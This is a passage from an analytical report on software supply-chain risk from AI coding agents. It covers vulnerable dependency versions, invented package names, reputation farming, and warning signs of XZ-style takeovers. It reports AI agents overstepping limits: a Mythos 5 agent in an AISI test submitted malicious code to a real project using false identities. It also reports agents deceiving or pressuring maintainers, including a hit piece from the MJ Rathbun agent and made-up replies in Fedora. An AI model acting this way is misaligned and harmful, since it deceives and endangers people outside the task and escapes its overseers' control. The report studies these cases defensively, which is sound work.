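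The best evidence on agents' package choices in real projects comes from GitHub pull requests. For *AIDev*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) collected 932,791 pull requests written by coding agents. Two research groups have used a subset of these, 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 popular projects, to study dependencies.

*Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests written by AI agents with 6,618 written by people for the same set of projects. The researchers found 117,062 dependency changes in total. For each added package or version change, they checked whether the chosen version had a security flaw that was already public at the time.

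| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Versions chosen | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known flaw | 924 (2.5%) | 659 (1.6%) |
| Flawed versions that needed a major upgrade to fix | 340 (36.8%) | 85 (12.9%) |
| Flawed versions removed or replaced | 826 | 1,975 |

A major upgrade, such as from version 1 to version 2, often requires changes to the code that uses the package. Cases involving major upgrades account for most of the gap between agents and people. Without them, agents chose a flawed version 1.6% of the time and people 1.4%. Agents may sometimes recall a version from years ago, which could explain this pattern, but Singla and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

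Agents' changes left the projects with 98 more flawed dependencies overall, while people's changes left them with 1,316 fewer. This comparison may be unfair to the agents, because people may have been given more of the work of fixing old flaws. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups probably had different tasks and use the human figures only as background. The flaws agents introduced were also less often critical, at 12.0% compared with 23.3% for people.

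### How often agents add a dependency

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) reports more reassuring results. It examined 26,760 of the same agent pull requests, those for projects in JavaScript or TypeScript, Python, Go and C#. Only 345 (1.3%) added a new dependency. The agents named a version for 75% of the dependencies they added.

The 1.3% is a share of pull requests, while the 2.5% is a share of version choices. If an agent starts a new project and lists 50 packages in one pull request, Twist and Zhang count one pull request, and Singla and colleagues count 50 choices. Singla and colleagues also include updates to existing dependencies and cover more programming languages. Agents could therefore add dependencies rarely but several at a time, and the 345 pull requests added about six each on average.

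The 75% and 2.5% figures are compatible, because an agent can specify a version that has a well-known flaw.

Even so, the two studies' counts don't fully match. Twist and Zhang found 2,128 new dependencies, whereas the percentages in Singla and colleagues' paper imply that agents added about 24,000. The extra languages can't explain most of this gap, because 72% of all the changes Singla and colleagues found were in npm, which both studies cover, and Twist and Zhang found only 95 new npm dependencies.

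The most likely reason for the difference is that the two studies read the files differently. Singla and colleagues reconstructed each dependency file before and after the change, while Twist and Zhang searched the added lines for certain patterns. One method may have missed many additions, or the other may have counted some more than once. The 1.3% may therefore be an underestimate.

Both studies describe agents that are now old. The pull requests date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) counts 21,799 from OpenAI Codex, 4,970 from GitHub Copilot, 4,827 from Devin, 1,541 from Cursor and 459 from Claude Code. All the projects had more than 100 stars on GitHub, so they probably had more careful reviewers than a typical private project.

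### Outdated versions in newer agents

Sharma and colleagues ran a much more recent experiment, using the versions that were current on 2 October 2026. They ran each of 60 tasks three times and checked whether the agent's choice would allow the newest release. Among the runs where the agent used the expected package, Opus 5.5 picked an outdated version 29% of the time (42 of 146 runs), while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so 39% of the time (54 of 139 runs).

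Much of this came from GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as tests. It has no install command that looks up the newest version, so the agents typed a version from memory, and it was outdated every time. For the other five ecosystems, the rates of outdated versions were 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Agents rarely chose an outdated version when they used a command that fetches the latest release. They chose some of the older versions deliberately, because the newest one would not have worked with the rest of the project.

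Sharma and colleagues also built a program that rejects outdated versions and gives the agent the version to use instead. It corrected 93% of Opus's outdated choices and 96% of DeepSeek's. In 11 runs, DeepSeek treated the correction as a possible prompt injection, usually because the suggested version was newer than anything in its training data.

An outdated version doesn't necessarily have a security flaw, so these rates aren't comparable with the 2.5%. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to write Python code and name the version of each package. Among the tasks where a model named versions, 36.7% to 55.7% included at least one version with a known flaw, much higher than the 2.5%.

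This looks far worse than 2.5% partly because Wang and colleagues counted tasks, each of which could involve several packages. Their models also worked from memory, without an agent's tools or an existing project. The models typically named versions released 9 to 31 months before their training data ended. Most of the flaws were public by the time the data ended, so it could have included the warnings.

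### Why a vulnerable version is not a sign of an attacker

A known flaw in a package is normally an honest programmer's mistake that somebody later found and the project fixed in a new version. An agent that still chooses the old version also makes a mistake. Criminals may exploit the flaw, but its presence is not evidence that an attacker wrote the package or influenced the agent.

A malicious release usually looks better by these measures. The backdoored version of XZ Utils and the poisoned versions of Axios had no public warnings when they came out. Singla and colleagues' method would have counted them as safe at that point, and a program that insists on the latest release could have steered an agent towards them. The 2.5% therefore measures carelessness about publicly known flaws, not how often agents install something malicious.

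### Invented package names

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often models invent package names. In April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 produced a total of 199,840 answers to programming requests. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were invented, depending on the model, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name.

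These figures come from the fourth version of the paper, published in November 2026. Earlier versions gave 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because Churilov used old lists of packages and misread some correct code. A Python package can have one name in the registry and another in the code that uses it, and Churilov had counted some of the names used in code as invented packages. For the fourth version, Churilov checked the names against the live registries.

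All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models. But registry rules block some of the names, and Churilov did not determine how many an outsider could still register.

Spracklen and colleagues' original 2025 study covered 16 older models and 576,000 code samples. Invented names made up 5.2% of package mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, almost the same as the best model in 2026. The clearest improvement was in the leading open model, DeepSeek V3.2, which did about as well as the newer commercial models. Churilov reused the original requests, which may have entered the newer models' training data and made their rates artificially low.

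Smaller models still do much worse. Djire, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models. Giving the models relevant reference material reduced the rate to 11.5%. The models Churilov tested had no such help, so an agent that checks a registry first should do better than they did.

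An invented name is harmless until somebody registers it. People registered 25 of the 2,282 names in Churilov's data, or about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of these packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep them away from attackers. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

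The list of names invented by all five models was accidentally public for most of that time. Churilov used the mistake to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. In the main comparison, nobody registered any of the 87 published names, while people registered 2 of 101 similar unpublished names. This is mildly reassuring, but the groups were so small that the test could reliably detect only a large increase, from 1% to at least about 10%.

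### The chance of an invented name in one project

At a rate of 3.6% to 5.0% per mention, the chance that a project includes at least one invented package grows with the number of mentions. Suppose a model writes a project with 20 package mentions, and each has the same independent chance *p* of being invented. The chance that all 20 are real is (1 − *p*)²⁰, so the chance of at least one invention is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰. With *p* at 3.6%, this is 1 − 0.964²⁰, or about 52%. With *p* at 5.0%, it is about 64%.

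The mentions are probably not independent. A project often mentions the same package in several files, and a model that has invented a name may use it again. Claude Haiku 4.5's 1,098 invented mentions included only 605 different names. If the 20 mentions referred to only eight packages, each either real or invented in every mention, the chance would fall to between 25% and 34%.

The risk also varies with a project's language and subject. Every model invented package names more often for Python than for JavaScript, and a project that needs obscure tools probably carries more risk than an ordinary web shop. The average project would still have 0.7 to 1.0 mentions of invented packages, but they would be concentrated in fewer projects, so the share of projects with at least one is probably lower than 52% to 64%.

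Far fewer projects contain an invented name that somebody has registered. If people register about 1% of invented names, and models generate those as often as the rest, roughly one project in 100 would contain a registered one after six months, and fewer still would contain malware.

### One invented name in 237 repositories

Copying can make one invented package name much more common than these averages suggest. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces the invented name react-codeshift, a blend of two real tools' names, to a GitHub project that added 47 model-written skills in October 2025. At least two of those skills included instructions for agents to run the package. Other people copied the project, and by January 2026 the name was in 237 repositories.

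Nobody had registered the name, so Eriksen claimed it on 14 January with a harmless placeholder. Any attacker could have done the same during the previous three months. The package was downloaded about 74 times on the first day, which Eriksen attributes mainly to automated copying and security scanners, and one to four times a day after that. Eriksen concludes that agents were following the skills. That is plausible, but download counts don't show who ran a command, and the published figures cover less than a week.

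## AI agents that build reputations as contributors

Coding agents also submit changes to open source projects, which is how Jia Tan started at XZ Utils. Few criminals have Jia Tan's patience, but an agent can write a small, useful patch in minutes, so building a record of accepted contributions now takes much less work.

### Kai Gritun

On 1 February 2026, someone created a GitHub account under the name Kai Gritun. In about two weeks, the AI agent using the account opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, which led to 23 commits in 22 projects. The projects that had accepted a change or were still considering one included Nx, a tool for building large applications, and a Cloudflare developer kit.

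Kai Gritun was an AI agent, but its profile did not mention this. Nolan Lawson, who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB, found out when the agent emailed him to introduce itself, cite changes that maintainers had already accepted, and offer to start with small tasks. The account also advertised paid services, so self-promotion is a more likely motive than sabotage. Nobody reported any harmful code in its contributions.

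A patient attacker could begin in the same way, but Kai Gritun's accepted changes were spread across many projects, almost all of which took only one commit. Jia Tan, by contrast, worked with one maintainer for more than a year before publishing a release. Kai Gritun's list of accepted changes might impress someone who glanced at the profile, but it would be a poor reason to share publishing rights, and no project is known to have given Kai Gritun those rights.

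### Reputation farming before agents

People were already collecting credit they had not earned, a practice maintainers call reputation farming. In June 2024, three months after the discovery of the XZ backdoor, Bennett Pursell of the Linux Foundation warned that some accounts were commenting on closed discussions or approving closed pull requests, which could make them look like contributors. Solar Designer (2024) passed on the warning in *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs*, along with a second example. Someone had opened a GitHub pull request with a change that was already being added to Linux by another route. When the change went in, GitHub marked the request as accepted, although its sender had nothing to do with the work.

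Pursell advised projects to lock old discussions. Solar Designer disliked this because late additions are sometimes useful.

A maintainer can expose such false credit by checking the old discussion for what the person actually did. That check would not have helped with Kai Gritun, whose accepted changes were real.

### What agents make cheaper

Agents reduce the work an attacker must do to build a reputation, but they don't make accounts age faster. An account's age therefore remains harder to fake than its number of accepted changes, although an attacker can age many accounts at once.

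Suppose one person can keep up a single convincing identity by hand, or 200 with the help of agents, and that one identity in 100 eventually becomes a maintainer somewhere. Using agents would take the attacker from a 1% chance of one success to an average of two successes. These numbers are invented, and 200 accounts run by the same system might resemble one another so closely that exposing one would expose the rest. But a long clean history could still become weaker evidence of honesty, because agents make it much less work for an attacker to build one. No publicly documented attacker has yet run a campaign like this.

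### The AI Security Institute's incident

The clearest case of an agent trying to get malicious code into a real project came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The test measured how well seven models could break into simulated company networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

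In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a public open source project unconnected to the test. It researched the project's maintainers and used several false identities to press for approval. Under one, it posed as a user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The agent also tried to persuade people, or their coding agents, to run harmful code.

A member of the public became suspicious of the code, examined it in an isolated environment and posted a warning. The maintainer then rejected the change. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic, and the institute stopped the runs within about an hour. It has found no evidence of real-world harm.

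The test conditions were far from ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents had been neither told to deceive anyone nor specifically forbidden to do so. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended limits. AISI doesn't consider this a full explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

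AISI also warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The 19 actions were mostly part of one agent's sustained effort. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI had not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions, so the counts of 17 and two can't be compared as rates.

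The number of runs is a slightly better basis for comparison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, and AISI reports them in one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. But even the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and other material, and later agents found and used them.

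### Why the agent treated a real person as fair game

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this was an honest mistake. They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for using the term. For example, it inferred that a maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for Claude, but a human maintainer who used a coding agent would have had the same file.

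The researchers then returned to the point just before the agent submitted its code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary it was working from, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the model continue in a simulator. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. When asked directly, the model usually acknowledged that the attack would harm a real person.

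Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reached whatever conclusion let it continue the task. The evidence supports that description, though they acknowledge that it depends heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

They also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios in which earlier attempts at a security task had failed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in at most 1% of runs, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, never did. However, the newer Anthropic models more often suspected that someone was testing their conduct, which may partly explain their low rates. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs its written reasoning included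 the conclusion that the results it was getting were fabricated.

Such incidents seem rare outside tests of this kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, including records from testing and training. The search found four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and no others of similar severity. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed the models had no internet access.

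### Days instead of years

The agent in the AISI case spent 34 hours trying to get its code accepted, according to The Hacker News, while Jia Tan prepared for 848 days. Both campaigns used false identities to pressure a maintainer. At XZ Utils, those identities promoted someone who had been helping Lasse Collin for months, whereas in the agent's campaign, one identity unknown to the project vouched for another.

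Like the people who clumsily approached the OpenJS Foundation, the agent asked for a great deal before doing much work, so this was not a slow trust-building attack. The agent didn't need patience because it had little to lose by failing. After the challenge, it considered adopting a new identity, whereas someone in Jia Tan's position would have lost years of work by doing so.

Its failure shows that ordinary review can stop a hurried agent. But AISI calls the margin narrow in several cases, because people's vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, prevented success. The case doesn't show how a maintainer would respond to an agent that had spent six months fixing bugs first.

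### The load on maintainers

Review works only if somebody has time to do it, and AI-written contributions have left maintainers with less time. *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), from Axios (the news site, not the JavaScript library), reports that agents were flooding volunteer maintainers with security reports that lacked specific details. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026) describes a shift from reporting problems to sending finished changes. Neil suspects that many of the people sending these changes don't use the projects and want to improve their GitHub profiles because recruiters look at them.

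A maintainer with a longer queue has less time to review each change, which helps an attacker even if all the other changes in the queue were submitted in good faith.

Refusing a contribution can also create work for maintainers. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) describes how a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, closed a change proposed by an agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human who can show they understand any new code. The agent responded by publishing an article attacking the maintainer's character, which he took as an attempt to shame him into accepting the change. The agent's operator later came forward.

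Programmers merged 220 million pull requests a month on GitHub in 2026, up threefold in less than a year, according to GitHub figures cited by Willison (2026). The total presumably includes many changes that people made to their own projects with their own agents, so it is a poor measure of how many came from strangers.

AI can also help an overworked maintainer. In *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026), a Perl programmer describes reviewing and merging 575 AI-assisted changes to 20 repositories, and finding security holes and bugs that had been there for years. About 27 changes a day leaves little time for each one, but the programmer already knew the code and had chosen to start the work, unlike a volunteer who receives that many from strangers.

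### An agent behind a trusted account

In May 2026, an AI agent used the account of an existing contributor to Fedora, a Linux distribution. LWN.net's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* reports that the agent reassigned bug reports, posted made-up replies and persuaded maintainers to accept questionable code into Anaconda, Fedora's installer. When a maintainer objected to one incorrect fix, the agent kept defending it until the maintainer gave in.

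The code went out in a release on 26 May and the project reversed it on 2 June, according to The Context (2026). Adam Williamson, who works on Fedora's quality testing, uncovered the activity by going through the account's history. The account's owner told Williamson that someone had stolen his login and that he had not been running the agent. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* describes the account as hijacked, but the public evidence seems to be mainly the owner's statement. There is no sign that the code was meant to do harm.

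Unlike Kai Gritun, this agent didn't have to build a record because it had someone else's. Fedora already had rules on disclosing AI use and verifying identity, but as LinuxSecurity points out, such rules can't force anyone to be honest. The agent may also have had an advantage in the argument, since it could keep replying long after a volunteer had run out of time to answer.

### Limits and vouching

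During 2026, projects gained several ways to restrict contributions from outsiders. In February, GitHub (2026) let them turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who already have the right to change the code. In June, it introduced a cap on how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once, as Visual Studio Magazine (2026) reports. Later that month, GitHub (2026) let projects stop outsiders from opening issues as well. Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, mentions a growing list of maintainers who no longer accept pull requests.

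A cap on pull requests in each project would have done little to slow Kai Gritun, because the agent opened barely more than one per repository on average. Caps work better against a contributor who sends many pull requests to the same project.

Other projects ask known members to vouch for newcomers. Vouch, a tool that the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released in February 2026, keeps a list of people whom a project's members have approved or denounced. Projects can use one another's lists, so a trustworthy contributor doesn't have to earn approval separately at each one, but one careless approval could open several projects to an attacker. Each of the 22 projects that accepted Kai Gritun's work might have been willing to give such an approval.

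### Judging the contributor or the code

Maintainers who judge contributors by identity do so mainly to save time. A maintainer with time to read only two of ten changes has to choose, and checking a sender's recent activity takes seconds. Nicholas Tindle, who maintains the AI agent AutoGPT, has said that he is much more willing to look at a change if its sender hasn't just opened five or ten worthless ones. The Context also argues that every change should come from a person who will take responsibility for it and would lose something if it proved bad. An agent's operator loses almost nothing by abandoning a two-week-old account.

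Judging contributions by their sender hurts honest newcomers. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article, cites a study of 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI work. Maintainers rejected about 98% of them, most commonly without giving a reason. That figure doesn't show whether the filtering was fair, because it covers only changes that maintainers had already judged bad. It would be more useful to know how many good changes they also rejected.

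Identity is also a weak defence against the attacks in which trust matters most. Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that the new limits reduce the volume of contributions but don't solve the problem of trust. The malicious XZ Utils releases and the Shai-Hulud worm came from accounts that people already trusted. Stricter rules for newcomers may even give attackers more reason to steal an established account or patiently build one up. Chiang thinks projects need more reviewers and better control over who may do what.

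Pipeline Mag favors rejecting changes for reasons anyone can check, such as duplicating another change or stopping the software from building. This is fairer to newcomers, but Jia Tan's early patches would have passed, as would most changes written by a competent agent. A contributor's record is useful for deciding which changes to read first, but it is a much worse reason to read a change less carefully.

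The person who caught the AISI agent had very little track record himself. A Chinese-language profile, 字母榜's *AI开小号骗人，被大学生抓包了* (2026), identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science graduate who had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships and was contributing to open source projects to improve his CV. Under GitHub's strictest limits short of turning pull requests off, he could still have commented on the malicious change, but he could not have proposed changes himself, so he would have had little reason to be involved in the project.

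## Warning signs in contributors' behaviour

A patient attacker's early work contains nothing harmful, so maintainers have to rely on behaviour to recognise one in time. In April 2024, soon after the XZ backdoor was discovered, Ginn and Arasaratnam published a list of behaviours to watch for. Researchers have since searched Jia Tan's record for patterns that software could detect in other projects.

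### The signs published in 2024

The list, part of their alert about the approach to the OpenJS Foundation, has eight signs, and honest people can show all of them.

| Warning sign | Innocent conduct that can look the same |
|---|---|
| Friendly but persistent pursuit of a maintainer by someone little known | A user whose own work is waiting for a fix |
| A newcomer's request to become a maintainer | A volunteer offering to help a neglected project |
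| Endorsements from other unknown accounts | Ordinary users, who seldom write until something annoys them |
| False urgency | A report of a real and serious flaw |
| Departures from normal build and release practice | Modernising an old build system |
| Contributed files that people can't read | Sample files for testing a program |
| Code that is hard to understand | Code written for speed, or by a beginner |
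| Security problems that gradually get worse | A series of honest mistakes |

In the XZ case, innocent behaviour also showed some of these warning signs. Compression projects commonly keep compressed files for testing, so Jia Tan's unreadable files didn't look out of place. Freund's warning was urgent for good reason. After the attack, according to Przymus and Durieux, some developers began moving projects away from the kind of build system that had hidden the backdoor, which was also a departure from normal practice.

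The signs also appear at different times. In the XZ attack, the pressure on Lasse Collin began in April 2022, 22 months before the malicious release, while the unreadable files arrived only with that release. Most signs that appear early enough to prevent a takeover involve personal behaviour, which is the hardest kind of sign to judge.

Ginn and Arasaratnam are sometimes more confident than the evidence allows. They cite the less secure function that Jia Tan contributed in 2021 as an example of gradually worsening security and present it as a test of who would notice, but its connection with the attack is unproven.

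Another sign, according to Bachmeyer, is claiming that a project has security flaws without giving any details that would help fix them. He considers anyone who does this "probably up to no good". That judgment was already harsh in 2024, and the sign has become weaker since AI agents began sending maintainers large numbers of vague security reports.

The alert also advises maintainers to notice how an exchange makes them feel, because attackers may try to make them doubt themselves or feel they aren't doing enough. Collin's apologies for his slowness fit this pattern, but an overworked volunteer can feel inadequate even when nobody is manipulating them. Ginn and Arasaratnam acknowledge that software can hardly detect this kind of manipulation, and they call good support for maintainers the main deterrent.

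### The phases of the XZ attack

Przymus and Durieux made the most detailed study of Jia Tan's conduct. They collected 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub activity records and 307 mailing list messages, and checked 62 email addresses against a data breach database. They classified the discussions by hand and used software to sort the changed lines into code, documentation, tests and translations.

They then divided the attack into five phases, each starting with a new kind of activity by Jia Tan or with code that the attack needed. They compared Jia Tan's activity with Collin's month by month.

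The small project suddenly became busier in the second phase, which began when Collin first accepted Jia Tan's work. Eight people joined a mailing list that previously had 29 active users, and six of the eight were active only during that phase. The project recorded 65 commits with a thank-you message, compared with an earlier median of 16 a year and a maximum of 49. Jia Tan later took over announcements and users' questions, and replaced Collin's email address with their own in the form for reporting problems.

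Most of this would also happen if an honest volunteer revived a neglected project. New users would appear, the maintainer would thank more people, and the volunteer would gradually take over chores. The change of email address is more suspicious, but someone who answers most of the questions has a plausible reason for it.

Przymus and Durieux concede that it is hard to tell this pattern from an enthusiastic contributor's. They studied a single attack, had no access to private messages, and could not always tell who had prepared a commit. They also acknowledge that knowing the outcome may have affected how they interpreted Jia Tan's actions. Among other suggestions, they propose that projects could credit automated changes to the tool that made them, so that nobody gains a reputation from those changes. This does not require judging anyone's motives.

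### Fast risers in 20 projects

Ruby Nealon's *Beneath the Mask* compared Jia Tan with contributors to other projects. Nealon collected GitHub and code records from XZ Utils and 19 other projects connected with systemd, the Linux component through which the backdoor reached sshd. Storing the records in a graph database, which links people, commits and projects, made it possible to search all 20 projects at once.

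In one search, Nealon looked for people who began accepting their own pull requests without anyone else's review soon after they started contributing. Of 1,996 people who had opened a pull request, 40 had accepted their own without review at least once. Nealon kept those who first did so within 24 months of their first contribution, then removed people who had started more than four years earlier and a few unclear cases, which left four people.

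The other search looked for people who had written more than 5% of a project's commits while active for less than 20% of its history. It also returned four people after Nealon removed those who had started more than four years earlier. The table shows everyone either search flagged, with a dash where a search did not flag the person.

| Contributor | Months before first unreviewed merge | Unreviewed merges | Share of commits | Share of project's history |
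|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia Tan | 10 | 24 | 17.4% | 12.5% |
| A | 2 | 43 | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| B | 7 | 7 | – | – |
| C | 20 | 3 | – | – |
| D | – | – | 7.2% | 16.7% |
| E | – | – | 18.4% | 18.3% |

Nealon investigated the other five and judged them all legitimate. Contributor A had become the main maintainer of a text-search library after meeting its former maintainer in person. Contributor B seemed new only because their earlier work was under a different email address.

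Contributor A, who was innocent, looks more suspicious than Jia Tan on most of these measures. Contributor A began merging unreviewed work sooner, did it more often, and wrote more of the project relative to the time spent there. Anyone who ranked suspects by these numbers would probably have investigated Contributor A first.

Nealon considers both searches promising because they return so few names. Four people are few enough to check by hand, and a project that ran the search regularly could have had an early warning, since Jia Tan's first unreviewed merge came in December 2022, 14 months before the malicious release. But Nealon based the searches on published descriptions of Jia Tan and set the thresholds after seeing the first results, so they were likely to find Jia Tan.

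The search excludes people who started more than four years earlier, so its results also depend on when it is run. Jia Tan wrote their first XZ commit in January 2022, so the same search today would exclude them. Nealon acknowledges that the study covers a small set of projects at one point in time and recommends adding mailing lists, where most of the pressure on Collin took place. Nealon also advises investigators not to presume malice, since some honest contributors use aliases or have little presence online.

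### Large changes, influence and working hours

In *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025) combined technical records with signs of how people behaved towards one another. They used XZ's commits, GitHub discussions and mailing list from 2008 to 2025, and compared Jia Tan mainly with Collin.

From January 2022 to June 2024, each of Jia Tan's changes to a file affected 132 lines on average, compared with 47 for Collin. The largest changes came around the time of the backdoor. The researchers also measured centrality, the importance of a person's position in a network that links authors to the files they changed. Jia Tan's centrality was high, with peaks around the time of the malicious changes.

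The sizes of the changes varied enormously, so a few very large ones could account for much of the difference. Jia Tan's focus on documentation and translations is another possible reason, because one harmless update there can replace hundreds of lines. High centrality is also normal for a co-maintainer.

Jia Tan's final malicious commits came at unusual hours, which could mean that a different person was using the account. Welsh and colleagues point out that Jia Tan had occasionally submitted harmless code at such hours too, so the times alone might not have seemed odd.

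Researchers also analysed Jia Tan's writing for features such as sentence length, punctuation and positive tone. An algorithm sorted the texts into groups, and the separation was clearest with two groups, which the researchers take as a possible sign of two authors. This is weak evidence, because the algorithm produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, and one person may write differently when announcing a release than when answering a complaint.

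Welsh and colleagues call their paper a research vision and claim only that such trends might reveal suspicious behaviour. They acknowledge that data on real attacks is scarce and that any alarm threshold would have to come from observing normal projects. Their comparison with Collin can't provide that threshold, because the behaviour of a single long-serving maintainer shows little about how behaviour varies among honest newcomers.

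### The problem of hindsight

The three studies share a serious weakness in that the researchers chose their measures after they knew who the attacker was. Almost anyone looks unusual if investigators measure enough traits. If researchers record 20 unrelated traits and count the most extreme 5% of contributors on each as unusual, an ordinary contributor has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of being unusual on at least one.

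Knowing the culprit also affects how people interpret ambiguous facts. Jia Tan's translations now look like a low-effort way to gain credibility, but if the XZ story had ended in 2023, they would have looked like dull work that someone had kindly taken on.

*ARMS*, the proposal for measuring contributors' reputations, has the same difficulty. Its worked example gives Jia Tan a low score because the account was new, had little public history, and proposed new features instead of fixes. Many honest newcomers fit that description, and the account's newness and short history would have mattered less each year. *ARMS* concedes that no reputation system works against someone who deliberately builds trust over time, but adds that such attacks take substantial resources.

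### What a fair test would need

*ARMS* also includes a plan for a better test. Researchers would measure the signals in projects with known incidents, such as event-stream, during a fixed period before each incident. They would do the same for similar projects without incidents, then report the errors at different alarm thresholds.

A test of warning signs for slow trust-building attacks should compare attackers mainly with legitimate new maintainers. Comparing Jia Tan with people who sent one patch and left would make the test too easy, since almost any new maintainer would stand out from them. The test should also exclude stolen accounts, because the thief inherits the real owner's history.

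Researchers would have to publish their signals and thresholds before looking at the cases, and use only information that was available before each attack came to light. They should also test the signals on attacks that were not used to design them, which rules out XZ for most existing proposals.

The result would still be imprecise because few takeovers are known. If a test caught four out of five attackers, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Some of the maintainers presumed legitimate might also be attackers who haven't acted yet, so correct alarms about them would be counted as false alarms.

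No public study appears to have met these conditions.

### One attacker among 100,000 newcomers

Even a signal that passed such a test could flag far more honest people than attackers if attackers are rare. Suppose that 100,000 people start contributing to open source projects and one of them is malicious. A signal that detects 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest people would probably catch the attacker, but it would also flag about 1,000 honest contributors. These figures are invented, and a real signal would probably be less accurate.

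The signal would wrongly flag 1% of 99,999 honest people, or about 1,000. It would very probably flag the attacker too. The chance that any one flagged person is the attacker is therefore

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 999.99) ≈ 0.095%,

or about one in 1,050.

Catching every attacker would barely raise the chance that a flagged contributor is one, leaving it at about one in 1,000. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about one in 106. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about systems that detect computer break-ins and concluded that false alarms are the factor that limits their performance.

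*One Detector Fits All* (2025), citing interviews with PyPI's maintainers, reports that the registry introduced a malware scanning project in 2020 and ended it two years later because of an overwhelming number of false alarms. The maintainers had about 20 minutes a week for this work.

The detector in *One Detector Fits All* fits into that time. With its false alarm rate set at 0.1%, it found 92 malicious packages and raised 81 false alarms in a test on new releases, so more than half of its alarms were right. But it missed 57% of the malicious packages. Its alarms were right much more often than those in the invented example, partly because malicious packages were far more common in the test than one in 100,000.

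### What a weak signal is good for

In the invented example, the signal still makes the search much easier. At half an hour per person, checking all 100,000 people would take 50,000 hours, while checking only those flagged would take about 500. A flagged person is about 95 times as likely to be the attacker as someone picked at random from the full group.

Watching fewer people would help even more. Suppose 500 of the newcomers get publishing rights at important projects, and the attacker is one of them. A 1% false alarm rate would then produce about five false alarms, and roughly one flagged person in six would be the attacker. The real false alarm rate would probably be higher, because new maintainers naturally do many of the things that made Jia Tan stand out.

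Combining signals also has limited value, because signals about fast-rising contributors are not independent. Both of Nealon's searches, for example, flagged Contributor A. If two signals of the same quality were independent, together they would flag only about ten honest people out of 100,000.

Responses to warning signs should be mild enough to be fair to the many innocent people they will affect. For a contributor with little history, *ARMS* recommends smaller pull requests or an extra review instead of rejection. It reserves stronger measures, such as barring someone from critical code, for cases where the score is low and many users could be harmed. A second review slows an honest contributor down, but a public accusation could drive them away.

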